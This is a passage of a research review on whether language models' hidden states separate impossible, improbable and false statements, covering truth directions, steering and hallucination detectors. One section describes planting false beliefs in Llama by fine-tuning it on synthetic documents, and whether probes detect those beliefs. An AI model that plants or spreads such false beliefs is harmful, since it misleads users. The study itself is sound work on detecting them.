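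### Ranking pairs is easier than judging a sentence

In the main tests, the vectors only had to rank two matched sentences. As with surprisal, a method can rank every pair correctly even if no single cut-off separates impossible sentences from improbable ones. In the invented example, the method gets every pair right, but the merely improbable airfryer sentence scores 12, higher than the impossible cloud sentence at 11.

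The predictions about cleaning and sleep suggest that real scores carry over between topics better than this. To predict a share for a single sentence, the regression must in effect place it on a common scale. However, it could do this because it had learned the scale from people's answers to other sentences in the same set. Kauf and colleagues' probes also labelled single sentences, and were nearly perfect on selectional violations like those in their training data. The main results of Lepori and colleagues don't show whether a cut-off fixed on one collection of sentences would work on another.

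Work on grammar gives some idea of how much a fixed cut-off reduces accuracy. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, built vectors in the same way from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and tested them in 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Using the vectors to classify single sentences with a fixed cut-off was generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities of matched sentences. Using them to rank matched pairs instead was still less accurate than using probabilities in small models, but more accurate in some of the larger ones.

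Averaging may be part of the problem, because a mean difference gives full weight to every number that differs between two categories, including numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. In the invented example, the second number seems to depend mostly on the topic. A score that ignored it would be 1 or 2 for the three improbable events and between 3 and 6 for the impossible ones, so a cut-off of 2.5 would separate them perfectly.

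Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this idea for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared the mean difference with a range of directions that give less weight to features that vary widely within a category. In all three of their models, one of these adjusted directions classified individual texts better than the mean difference did. They did not test plausibility, but if the same holds there, modal difference vectors underestimate how much information about impossibility models' hidden states contain.

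The small number of items is another reason to expect that better vectors exist. Each vector averages at most 70 differences, all from phrases built on the same pattern, so some accidental features of the particular endings will remain in the average. A few of the phrases also have doubtful labels, such as the one about washing hair with a rainbow. The vectors' success on other people's sentences shows that these accidental features don't dominate, but it can't show how much they reduce accuracy.

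### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A linear probe establishes "accessibility, not use" (Lee, 2026, *When Language Describes the Impossible*). The microscope sentences illustrate this difference, because the hidden states and output probabilities for them support opposite conclusions.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026) reports a similar gap for stories. Probes could reliably identify incoherent events from models' hidden states, but the models' own ratings of the stories' coherence did not adequately separate coherent stories from incoherent ones. Using reasoning models did not eliminate the problem. The paper also found that models were more sensitive to an event that clashes with its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to one that contradicts what the story has said about a character.

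The usual way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to change that information and see how the output changes. Lepori and colleagues did this by steering, or adding a vector to the hidden states as the model generates text. They wrote 30 new sentence beginnings, multiplied a vector by five and added it at every token position in the layer it came from. The table shows some completions from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

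| Steered towards | Someone measured the furniture using a… | Someone fed the child with a… |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (no steering) | tape measure, ruler | spoon, bottle of milk |
| improbable | laser, 3D scanner | bowl of soup, pizza |
| physically impossible | telescope, microscope | video game, snake |
| selectional violation | word, team | smile, good thing |

Other completions were less successful. When steered towards the physically impossible, the same model's completions for what to fix a car with included a "new car" and a "laser". When Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was steered towards selectional violations, its completions for what to hit a ball with included a hammer, a bat and a club, all of which are possible.

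Lepori and colleagues measured the effect of steering by computing each completion's surprisal under the unsteered model. Average surprisal was lowest without steering and rose in the expected order from improbable to impossible to nonsensical. But surprisal is a poor measure here because it also rises for malformed text, and some of Gemma's completions contained stray formatting code. The study didn't test random vectors of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the rise they would have caused too. If the vector for selectional violations was the longest of the three, it would have disturbed the model most for that reason alone. Asking people which completions were impossible would be a better test.

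Sadeghi and Becker's experiments include the missing kind of control. They adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount before comparing the effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the directions that read best. So a mean difference is a sensible choice for steering, but evidence that a direction steers well isn't evidence that it reads well, or the reverse.

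The steering results make it likely that adding the vectors to a model's hidden states can influence what it writes, but they don't show that the model uses the same information without steering.

### Grammar and plausibility are partly separate

Surprisal often gives similar scores to strange sentences and ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim use vectors to show that hidden states distinguish them better than surprisal does. One of their collections has a plausible and an implausible version of each test, and every sentence in the implausible version is a selectional violation. For instance, "The laptop bought the teacher" and "The laptop buy the teacher" are equally absurd, but only the second is ungrammatical.

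A vector that measured only how odd a sentence is would not separate such a pair well, because both sentences are odd. Li and Kim built their vectors from plausible sentences only and tested them on both plausible and implausible ones. Accuracy averaged 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, and the largest average drop in any model was 4.34 points. These drops are small, but accuracy was modest to begin with. In the five models with the strongest results, the successful vectors averaged about 67% on English sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

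They also checked that the vectors weren't just measuring probability by building some from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A vector based on probability would then have pointed the wrong way. Average accuracy fell by 3.19 points at most, and in some models it rose.

Grammar is not completely separate from other properties. Li and Kim counted a vector as successful on a set of sentences if it beat vectors built from shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. Grammar vectors succeeded on 56% of other grammar tests, but on only 11% of tests of other properties, which included truth, how easy a sentence is to picture, and Hu and colleagues' categories of possibility. Vectors built from those other properties succeeded on about 12% of the grammar tests. When Li and Kim subtracted from a grammar vector whatever it shared with the other properties, its accuracy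 hardly changed. When they subtracted what it shared with other grammar vectors, it could no longer be used to recognise grammatical sentences.

A detector of impossible claims should not be affected by bad grammar, so it would benefit from this separation. But most of the evidence concerns whether grammar vectors are unaffected by implausibility, rather than whether impossibility vectors are unaffected by bad grammar. Results on the second question are less clear. The improbable–impossible vector is the most relevant to such a detector, and its scores were related to people's ratings of both grammar and likelihood.

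## Does a signal of impossibility also mark false statements?

Most fabrications describe something that could have been true, so a signal of impossibility will detect them only if it also responds to ordinary false statements.

1. The capital of Australia is Canberra. (true)
2. The capital of Australia is Sydney. (false but possible)
3. The capital of Australia moves faster than light. (physically impossible)

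Australia could have chosen Sydney as its capital, so the second sentence is false but breaks no law of nature. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's hidden states for the three sentences are (1, 1), (1, 5) and (5, 1). Subtracting the first from the third gives the direction (4, 0), and the dot products of the three states with it are 4, 4 and 20. This direction separates the impossible sentence from the other two, but it doesn't separate the false sentence about Sydney from the true one about Canberra.

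The outcome changes if the model also registers that an impossible claim is false. Its hidden state for the third sentence might then be (5, 5), which makes the direction (4, 4) and the scores 8, 24 and 40. The false sentence, at 24, now stands out too. We can't determine by logic alone which arrangement a real model has, so the answer depends on how models represent truth and falsehood.

### How to find a truth direction

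In *The Geometry of Truth*, first released in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave language models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A boundary separated the hidden states of the true statements from those of the false ones, and the direction across it became known as a truth direction. One way to find this direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The same subtraction, applied to different sentences, produces a modal difference vector. Other researchers fit a linear probe instead. Most read the hidden state at the final full stop.

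Marks and Tegmark found that their truth directions also worked on other topics and sentence structures. But researchers call something a truth direction because it separates true statements from false ones in the training set, and it may do so by tracking something other than truth, such as how often words appear together. Paris and France, for example, appear together in text far more often than Paris and Australia.

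### What happens with "not"

Negation is a good test because it reverses that association. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, although it pairs a city with the wrong country. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that an earlier set of truth classifiers failed on negated statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the failure through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B by training a probe at each layer on 1,116 statements about cities. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that measured whether the city and country belong together would do the same. Middle-layer probes trained on the same data handled both forms.

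Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models use two truth directions, a general one and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that their relative importance depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained more after that. A truth direction from an early layer may therefore reflect little more than relatedness, which also distorts surprisal.

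*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) started from the hypothesis that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues report that it found truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to general knowledge questions.

### From triangles to Frodo

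Truth directions would reveal little about impossibility if they recorded only facts about cities. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Statements were true or false by definition (such as "A triangle has three sides"), by observation ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), by logic, within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or in ethics, where "true" meant that people generally accept the behaviour. Each kind except ethics had about 600 true and 600 false statements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

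This is the best evidence for some overlap between falsehood and impossibility. A triangle with four sides is impossible in every world, whereas many false statements of fact could have been true. Yet a probe trained on impossible statements also detects false statements of fact. Poulis and colleagues found something similar with arithmetic. They trained a probe at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and false versions that could never be right, and it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities.

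The evidence is weaker than it looks. These impossibilities are mathematical or logical, and we can't assume that a cake baking in a freezer belongs in the same category. The observational set also mixes errors that break a law of nature, such as the wrong boiling point for water, with errors that don't, such as the wrong capital, and a probe's overall score doesn't show whether it treats them differently. The story statements suggest that truth directions don't simply measure impossibility, since a claim can be true in Middle-earth and impossible anywhere else.

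Transfer is limited even between kinds of falsehood. Poulis and colleagues gave models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a version with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the models still encoded truth, but in a different direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact about a city also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the original in some layers.

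### Truth, likelihood and obedience

A truth direction might still just track surprisal, because true statements are usually more probable than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reversed that relationship by giving Llama 3.3 a series of questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made the next false answer more probable than the true one. A probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish translations still separated true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.982. The hidden states here contained information about truth that surprisal did not.

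The same probe failed when truth conflicted with an instruction. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, but the correct sum appeared in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. The AUROC was 0.070, meaning the probe nearly always scored the wrong sum in the right brackets higher. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions required a false answer, and it scored 1.000 on both tests. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove these confusions. Still, the result shows that a cleaner direction exists and that training on ordinary datasets does not find it.

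Ying and colleagues found a related gap. They collected cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question after a user claiming expertise gave a different one. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely beat guessing at identifying the switched answers (about 0.55), but a probe trained on every type of example did well on all of them. The researchers therefore argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one topic finds a mixture of them. Steering with the specialised directions made correct answers more probable, while steering with the general one made performance slightly worse, so a model may encode general truth without relying on it.

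False statements also differ in ways that truth directions miss. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of a historical era believed with claims that were false even by that era's standards. The direction separating the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The paper also notes that its truth probes may detect coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Truth probes are also sensitive to where a lie appears. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes worked on short conversations ending in a lie but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier.

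### Cities that don't exist

A fabricated reference names a paper that nobody wrote, so it is more like a statement about an invented city than a false statement about a real one, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled the invented statements "neither" because a model has no information that supports or contradicts them.

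Standard truth probes often labelled statements about the invented cities as true or false with high confidence, even when given a way to abstain. Probes trained on all three labels did much better. Their direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of their direction for "false". A claim can therefore lack the signal of truth without having the signal of falsehood, which a single scale from true to false can't represent.

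In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements about fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. They measured how far the models' hidden states for each group of statements were from those for true statements, averaging over the same number of models.

| Distance from true statements | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
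|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| About invented things | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| About fictional things | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

*Larger numbers mean that the two groups' hidden states have less similar distributions.*

Statements about invented things were only slightly further from true statements than ordinary false ones were, and much closer than fictional ones. Dies and colleagues then retrained their probe with the invented statements labelled as true and counted how many of its other judgments changed. Up to 40.6% changed for word meanings, but only 4.8% for cities. Labelling the fictional statements as true changed fewer than 10% of judgments on any topic.

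Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since models learned in training that Bikini Bottom belongs in cartoons. Style may also contribute, because the fictional names had different spelling patterns, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The spelling difference was smallest for cities, where the gap in hidden states was largest. Either way, a model can easily separate a claim from others when it recognises the claim as fiction, but it has no such familiarity with an invented reference.

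### Planting false facts

Researchers can also train a model to treat a false claim as true, then check whether its hidden states still reveal that the claim is false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, which means training the existing model further on new text. For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages to make the training data.

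They first applied a standard truth probe, trained on unrelated general knowledge. For all but the most absurd implanted facts, it now classified the false version as true and the real version as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes specifically to find the implanted falsehoods, holding out one fact at a time for testing. The probes had to classify the implanted true facts as true, so they could not succeed just by recognising that a fact came from synthetic documents.

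| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | all passed as genuine |
| Event the training data covers | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | 3 of 5 passed |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | detected |
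| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | detected |

Thus, only the implausible falsehoods produced a detectable signal. The two kinds of falsehood at the top of the table most resemble fabrications, and even a probe built to find them missed most.

However, the trace may not signal falsehood. Slocum and colleagues examined what one of their probes relied on and found features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is, as well as features for truth. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, which could explain part of what the probe detected. They warn that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

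The experiment also doesn't isolate impossibility. The four kinds of fact differ both in how plausible they are and in how much of the original training data contradicts them. Physics textbooks contradict an inverse cube law, but no training text could contradict a claim about an event that happened after the data was collected. Testing a false claim about a country's capital would help separate the two explanations, because the claim is possible but many documents contradict it.

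Stating a false fact in the prompt has a shallower effect. Slocum and colleagues found that the standard probe also classified such facts as true, but the model abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the facts under repeated objections more readily than models fine-tuned on a particular fact. A truth direction may therefore reflect what the current text presents as true, even when the model will soon revert to what it learned in training.

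### Square circles and liars

None of these experiments was designed to measure impossibility. Lee came closer in August 2026 with a study of contradictions and paradoxes in the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The study used 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, or the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case had a standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control that kept much of the vocabulary, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle", for a total of 85 statements.

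The model had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (an open conceptual question). It labelled 47 correctly (55.3%). It called 58 of them paradoxes, including half of the direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

Lee also trained linear probes to separate coherent statements from the rest, using the hidden state just before the model began its answer. Lee kept all five versions of each case together in either the training or the test data. The best probe, at layer 18, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two groups) of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's own labels, reduced to the same two groups. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers given only the statement's words or the length of the input reached at most 0.54, so the probe did not rely on vocabulary alone.

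Lee presents this as a small exploratory study and does not claim to have found a general concept of impossibility. It covers one model and 17 cases, and every coherent statement was a control, so a probe might have learned some other difference between controls and original cases. A square circle is also logically rather than physically impossible. None of the coherent controls was an ordinary false claim like the one about Sydney, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the same probe would flag such claims.

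### How far do the two signals overlap?

A signal of falsehood probably detects impossible claims better than a signal of impossibility detects false ones. Anything impossible is also false, and probes trained on false arithmetic or false definitions do transfer to false facts about the world. A truth direction may well give low scores to many impossible claims when a text states them as facts. There is much less reason to expect an impossibility direction to respond to the Sydney example. In the tests with implanted facts, probes caught implausible falsehoods but mostly missed plausible ones, which is evidence against it, although those probes were meant to detect falsehood, not impossibility.

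Nobody appears to have compared modal difference vectors with truth directions on the same sentences. Lepori and colleagues took their rule for scoring pairs from Marks and Tegmark, so the two methods would be easy to run side by side. Li and Kim had sentences for both truth and possibility, but they measured how separate each is from grammar, not how close the two are to each other.

The sentences used to build the modal difference vectors don't separate possibility from truth. They describe what an unnamed "someone" did. Somebody has surely baked a cake inside an airfryer, and nobody has baked one inside a freezer, so the improbable sentence is literally true and the impossible one is false. The same holds for most of the other pairs. A vector built from them could therefore measure possibility, truth or a mixture. Only sentences that are false but possible, like the one about Sydney, could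 distinguish these, and Hu and colleagues' four categories don't include one for such sentences.

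## Can surprisal or internal signals detect fabrication?

Most fabrications describe something possible, so most detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output probabilities or hidden states rather than for impossibility. These signs are fairly reliable for short factual questions, but they are weaker in long answers and often vanish when a model is confidently wrong. Some of the best published scores come from tests that reveal the answer.

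### Why fabrications are probable text

A language model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability, so its own output rarely has high surprisal, whether true or false. Surprisal can reveal a fabrication only where no token was very likely and the model chose one of many low-probability options.

Training doesn't remove such guesses. Kalai and colleagues trace them to calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. If a base model gave its more probable strings too much probability in total, scaling them down would reduce its training loss, so training tends to correct the mismatch. But people who mention someone's birthday usually give a date, so a calibrated model gives one too, even for a person whose birthday it never learned. It could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be a poor imitation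 of human text. (Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of this result in 2024, without prompts or the option of "I don't know".)

Chatbots go through further training, which could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday still scores better on average by guessing. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

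*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Both pressures would shift probability from "I don't know" to a specific guess, lowering its surprisal.

Surprisal also tends to drop as a fabrication continues. Once a model has written the first half of an invented name, the second half is easy to predict. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, measured how errors cluster in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators marked every passage that the source document contradicts or doesn't support. A word was part of an error 90% of the time if the word before it was, and 0.6% of the time otherwise. Itkin also cites a 2025 study by Snel and Oh, who found that entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC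 near 0.8 but did little better than chance on the later tokens.

### Being unsure is different from being implausible

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction before it answers. It is the average surprisal of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The example below uses invented probabilities and gives entropy and surprisal in bits.

| Question | The model's probabilities | Entropy | Surprisal of its answer | Is the answer true? |
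|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was a famous physicist born? | 97% on the right date | 0.45 | 0.04 | yes |
| When was an obscure clerk born? | equal for all 365 dates | 8.51 | 8.51 | almost never |
| A question with a popular wrong answer | 90% wrong answer, 10% right answer | 0.47 | 0.15 | no |
| Name a French city. | equal for 32 cities | 5.00 | 5.00 | yes |

All of these answers are plausible, even though the clerk's invented birthday has high surprisal. As with Adam Kalai's birthday, surprisal can't identify the right date, but it can separate questions the model can answer from those it can't.

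It can therefore detect only some fabrications. A cut-off of 6 bits would flag the clerk's birthday but not the French city. Any cut-off low enough to flag the popular wrong answer would also flag the city, because the model is nearly certain of the wrong answer and has no preference about the city. Itkin cites work by Simhi and colleagues confirming that detectors based on uncertainty miss errors a model makes with high confidence.

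### Detectors that read probabilities

The simplest detector uses perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Other detectors average the entropy at each position. Both methods need little extra compute because the model already calculates the token probabilities, but neither separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts.

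Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, removes much of the effect of wording. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Suppose we ask a model ten times where a treaty was signed. If it answers only "Paris", "in Paris" or "the French capital", all ten answers have the same meaning and the semantic entropy is 0. If it names Paris four times, Lyon three times, Lille twice and Nice once, the semantic entropy is about 1.8 bits. Grouping answers by meaning corrects for the competition between wordings that makes raw probabilities misleading, but a model that gives the same wrong city ten times still scores 0.

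The results depend heavily on the task. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) quotes AUROC scores for semantic entropy of 0.78 on questions asked in conversation, 0.55 on reading comprehension and 0.47 on summaries. The method may work poorly on summaries because two good summaries of an article can select different facts, which looks like disagreement.

Their own detector, HALT, needs only one answer. For each token, it uses the log probabilities of the chosen token and the strongest alternatives, 20 values in all, plus a few summaries such as the entropy among the alternatives. A small neural network processes the whole sequence in both directions and gives the answer a single classification. The order of the values matters, since HALT had an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 0.67 across ten kinds of task, while the best classifier using only averages and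 similar summaries scored 0.43. Answer length doesn't explain the result, since length alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

HALT has to be trained separately for each model. The score of a version trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when it was given Qwen's, barely above the 0.51 that Shapiro and colleagues calculate for weighted random guessing. If a high value meant that a claim was implausible in itself, we would expect HALT to transfer better between models.

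Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use a simpler rule. They collect token entropies from answers known to be correct. For a new answer, they calculate the average and highest token entropy, find the share of reference values below each, and take the geometric mean of the two shares. If 60% of the reference values are below the average and 99% are below the highest, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or about 0.77. The highest entropy matters because a long answer may contain just one invented name, whose effect an average would dilute.

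They tested ten models on eight sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. Their score did better than other methods that use a single answer and no hidden states, and about as well as methods that need several answers. The accompanying proof assumes that the entropies of successive tokens are independent, which they acknowledge isn't strictly true. Snel and Oh's result suggests one way the assumption fails, since only the first token of an error raises entropy.

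### Detectors that read hidden states

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an early detector of this kind, in 2023. Later researchers tested a version that uses a linear probe on the hidden state of the answer's last token, at whichever layer works best. This version works like a truth probe but is trained on answers to questions instead of plain statements.

A second approach looks for signs that the model recognises the person or thing in question. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in models' hidden states that correspond to whether a model knows an entity. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these directions also influence whether the model answers or declines. The model therefore uses this information, which a successful probe alone wouldn't show.

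A model can recognise a person's name without having learned a particular fact about them. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Kalai has written many papers, so a model could easily recognise his name and still have to guess the title. A signal that measures familiarity with the name might then make the invented title look more reliable than it is.

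Obeso and colleagues built probes for long answers, which mix true and invented details. They gave models thousands of requests for detailed text on subjects such as medicine, history and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out names, dates, places and citations in the answers and checked each one by searching the web. The probe scores every token, and the highest score within a name or date is used for the whole name or date, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

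The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe plus small changes to the model (LoRA) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

All three uncertainty measures did much worse on long answers than on trivia, while the probes' scores fell less. But on trivia, token entropy slightly outscored the linear probe in the smaller Llama 3.1 (0.94 to 0.92). *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from probes that can combine hidden-state values in non-linear ways.

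It is less clear what the probes detect. A probe on one model also worked on text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. It can't depend entirely on the writing model's uncertainty, because the model reading the text has no access to that. The probe may respond to names that the reading model doesn't recognise, or to the kinds of detail that models tend to invent.

The labels are another reason for doubt, because Obeso and colleagues treated a detail as fabricated if the search found either evidence against it or too little information to decide. A true but obscure detail could be labelled a fabrication, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to flag obscurity. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

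They also used the probes to stop a model before it finished a doubtful answer. On a hard set of factual questions, Llama 3.3 normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it whenever the probe score rose too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

### When the test gives the answer away

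Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of the reported progress in this field is an illusion. They compared 22 detectors on six datasets, but ran the full set of detectors only on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the other 11 models, which have between 3.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, with only four detectors on two datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that in four of the six datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A detector might therefore succeed by picking up differences in wording. To measure this, they built a baseline that uses no language model. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98.

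The table compares it with log probability and two supervised probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT. DRIFT, the paper's own method, takes hidden states from four of the later layers and uses the differences between every pair of layers.

| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt? | Text comparison | Log probability | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | yes | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
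| MedHallu (medicine) | yes | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Legal (court cases) | yes | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | yes | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | no | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on documents) | no | none | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

*Llama 3.3 70B. For log probability, the paper's text gives slightly different figures: 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth.*

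The criticism of HaluEval is convincing, mainly because DRIFT's score dropped from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran it on freely written answers to the HaluEval questions. A high score for the text comparison alone wouldn't prove that a probe used the same shortcut.

In this experiment, raw surprisal (negative log probability) distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones about as well as random guessing on nearly every dataset. On TruthfulQA and RAGTruth, the average surprisal of the two groups differed by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per token.

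SAPLMA and DRIFT did much better on HaluBench, averaging 0.88 across all 12 models. But DRIFT doesn't seem to have found a general signal of falsehood, because after training on HaluBench it scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. The text-comparison baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere describes it as at chance there. This baseline compares an answer with the reference answer, which the probes couldn't see, so its score doesn't show that the probes relied on wording. It does suggest that wording and correctness are connected in that dataset too.

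One detector measures how much a model's hidden states vary when it answers the same question ten times, and treats high variation as a sign of falsehood. It scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance, because the false answers were popular myths that the model repeated consistently. Treating low variation as the warning sign would have raised the score to 0.73, but someone checking ordinary text wouldn't know whether to look for high or low variation.

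Hussain and Kantarcioglu's boldest claim is that no detector works on RAGTruth, where they say every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. But in their own results, the detector based on variation scored 0.78 and another method scored 0.39. Other figures also conflict, such as DRIFT's score on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in an appendix. The claim about RAGTruth depends on these numbers, unlike the broad finding about prompts that contain the answers.

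### Why other papers report better scores

Several other detectors do well on RAGTruth.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA and DRIFT (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) | hidden states | 0.46–0.47 |
| Log probability (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) | output probabilities | 0.51–0.52 |
| Perplexity (Shapiro and colleagues) | output probabilities | 0.63 |
| HALT (Shapiro and colleagues) | sequence of output probabilities | 0.71 |
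| Two earlier detectors that Itkin cites | internal activations | 0.73 and 0.84 |
| LettuceDetect (Shapiro and colleagues) | the answer and its source | 0.83 |
| Itkin's detector | the answer, its source and surprisal | 0.84 |

*Itkin's detector judges individual words. HALT and LettuceDetect judge whole answers here.*

The amount of training data probably explains part of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probes on about 400 of the 500 RAGTruth answers they used. Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on roughly 60,000 answers from several datasets, and Itkin used RAGTruth's full training set of about 15,000. Training data can't explain the difference between 0.52 and 0.63 for log probability and perplexity, which need no training. The two teams used different Llama models and different samples, either of which could explain it.

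RAGTruth also differs from most of the datasets in that it counts a statement as an error if the source document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. The best way to find such errors is to compare the answer with the document. Itkin's detector scored 0.832 using only features of the text, such as whether each word appears in the source. Adding surprisal and a measure of whether the source implies each sentence raised the score to 0.845 in the same run, so surprisal can't have contributed much.

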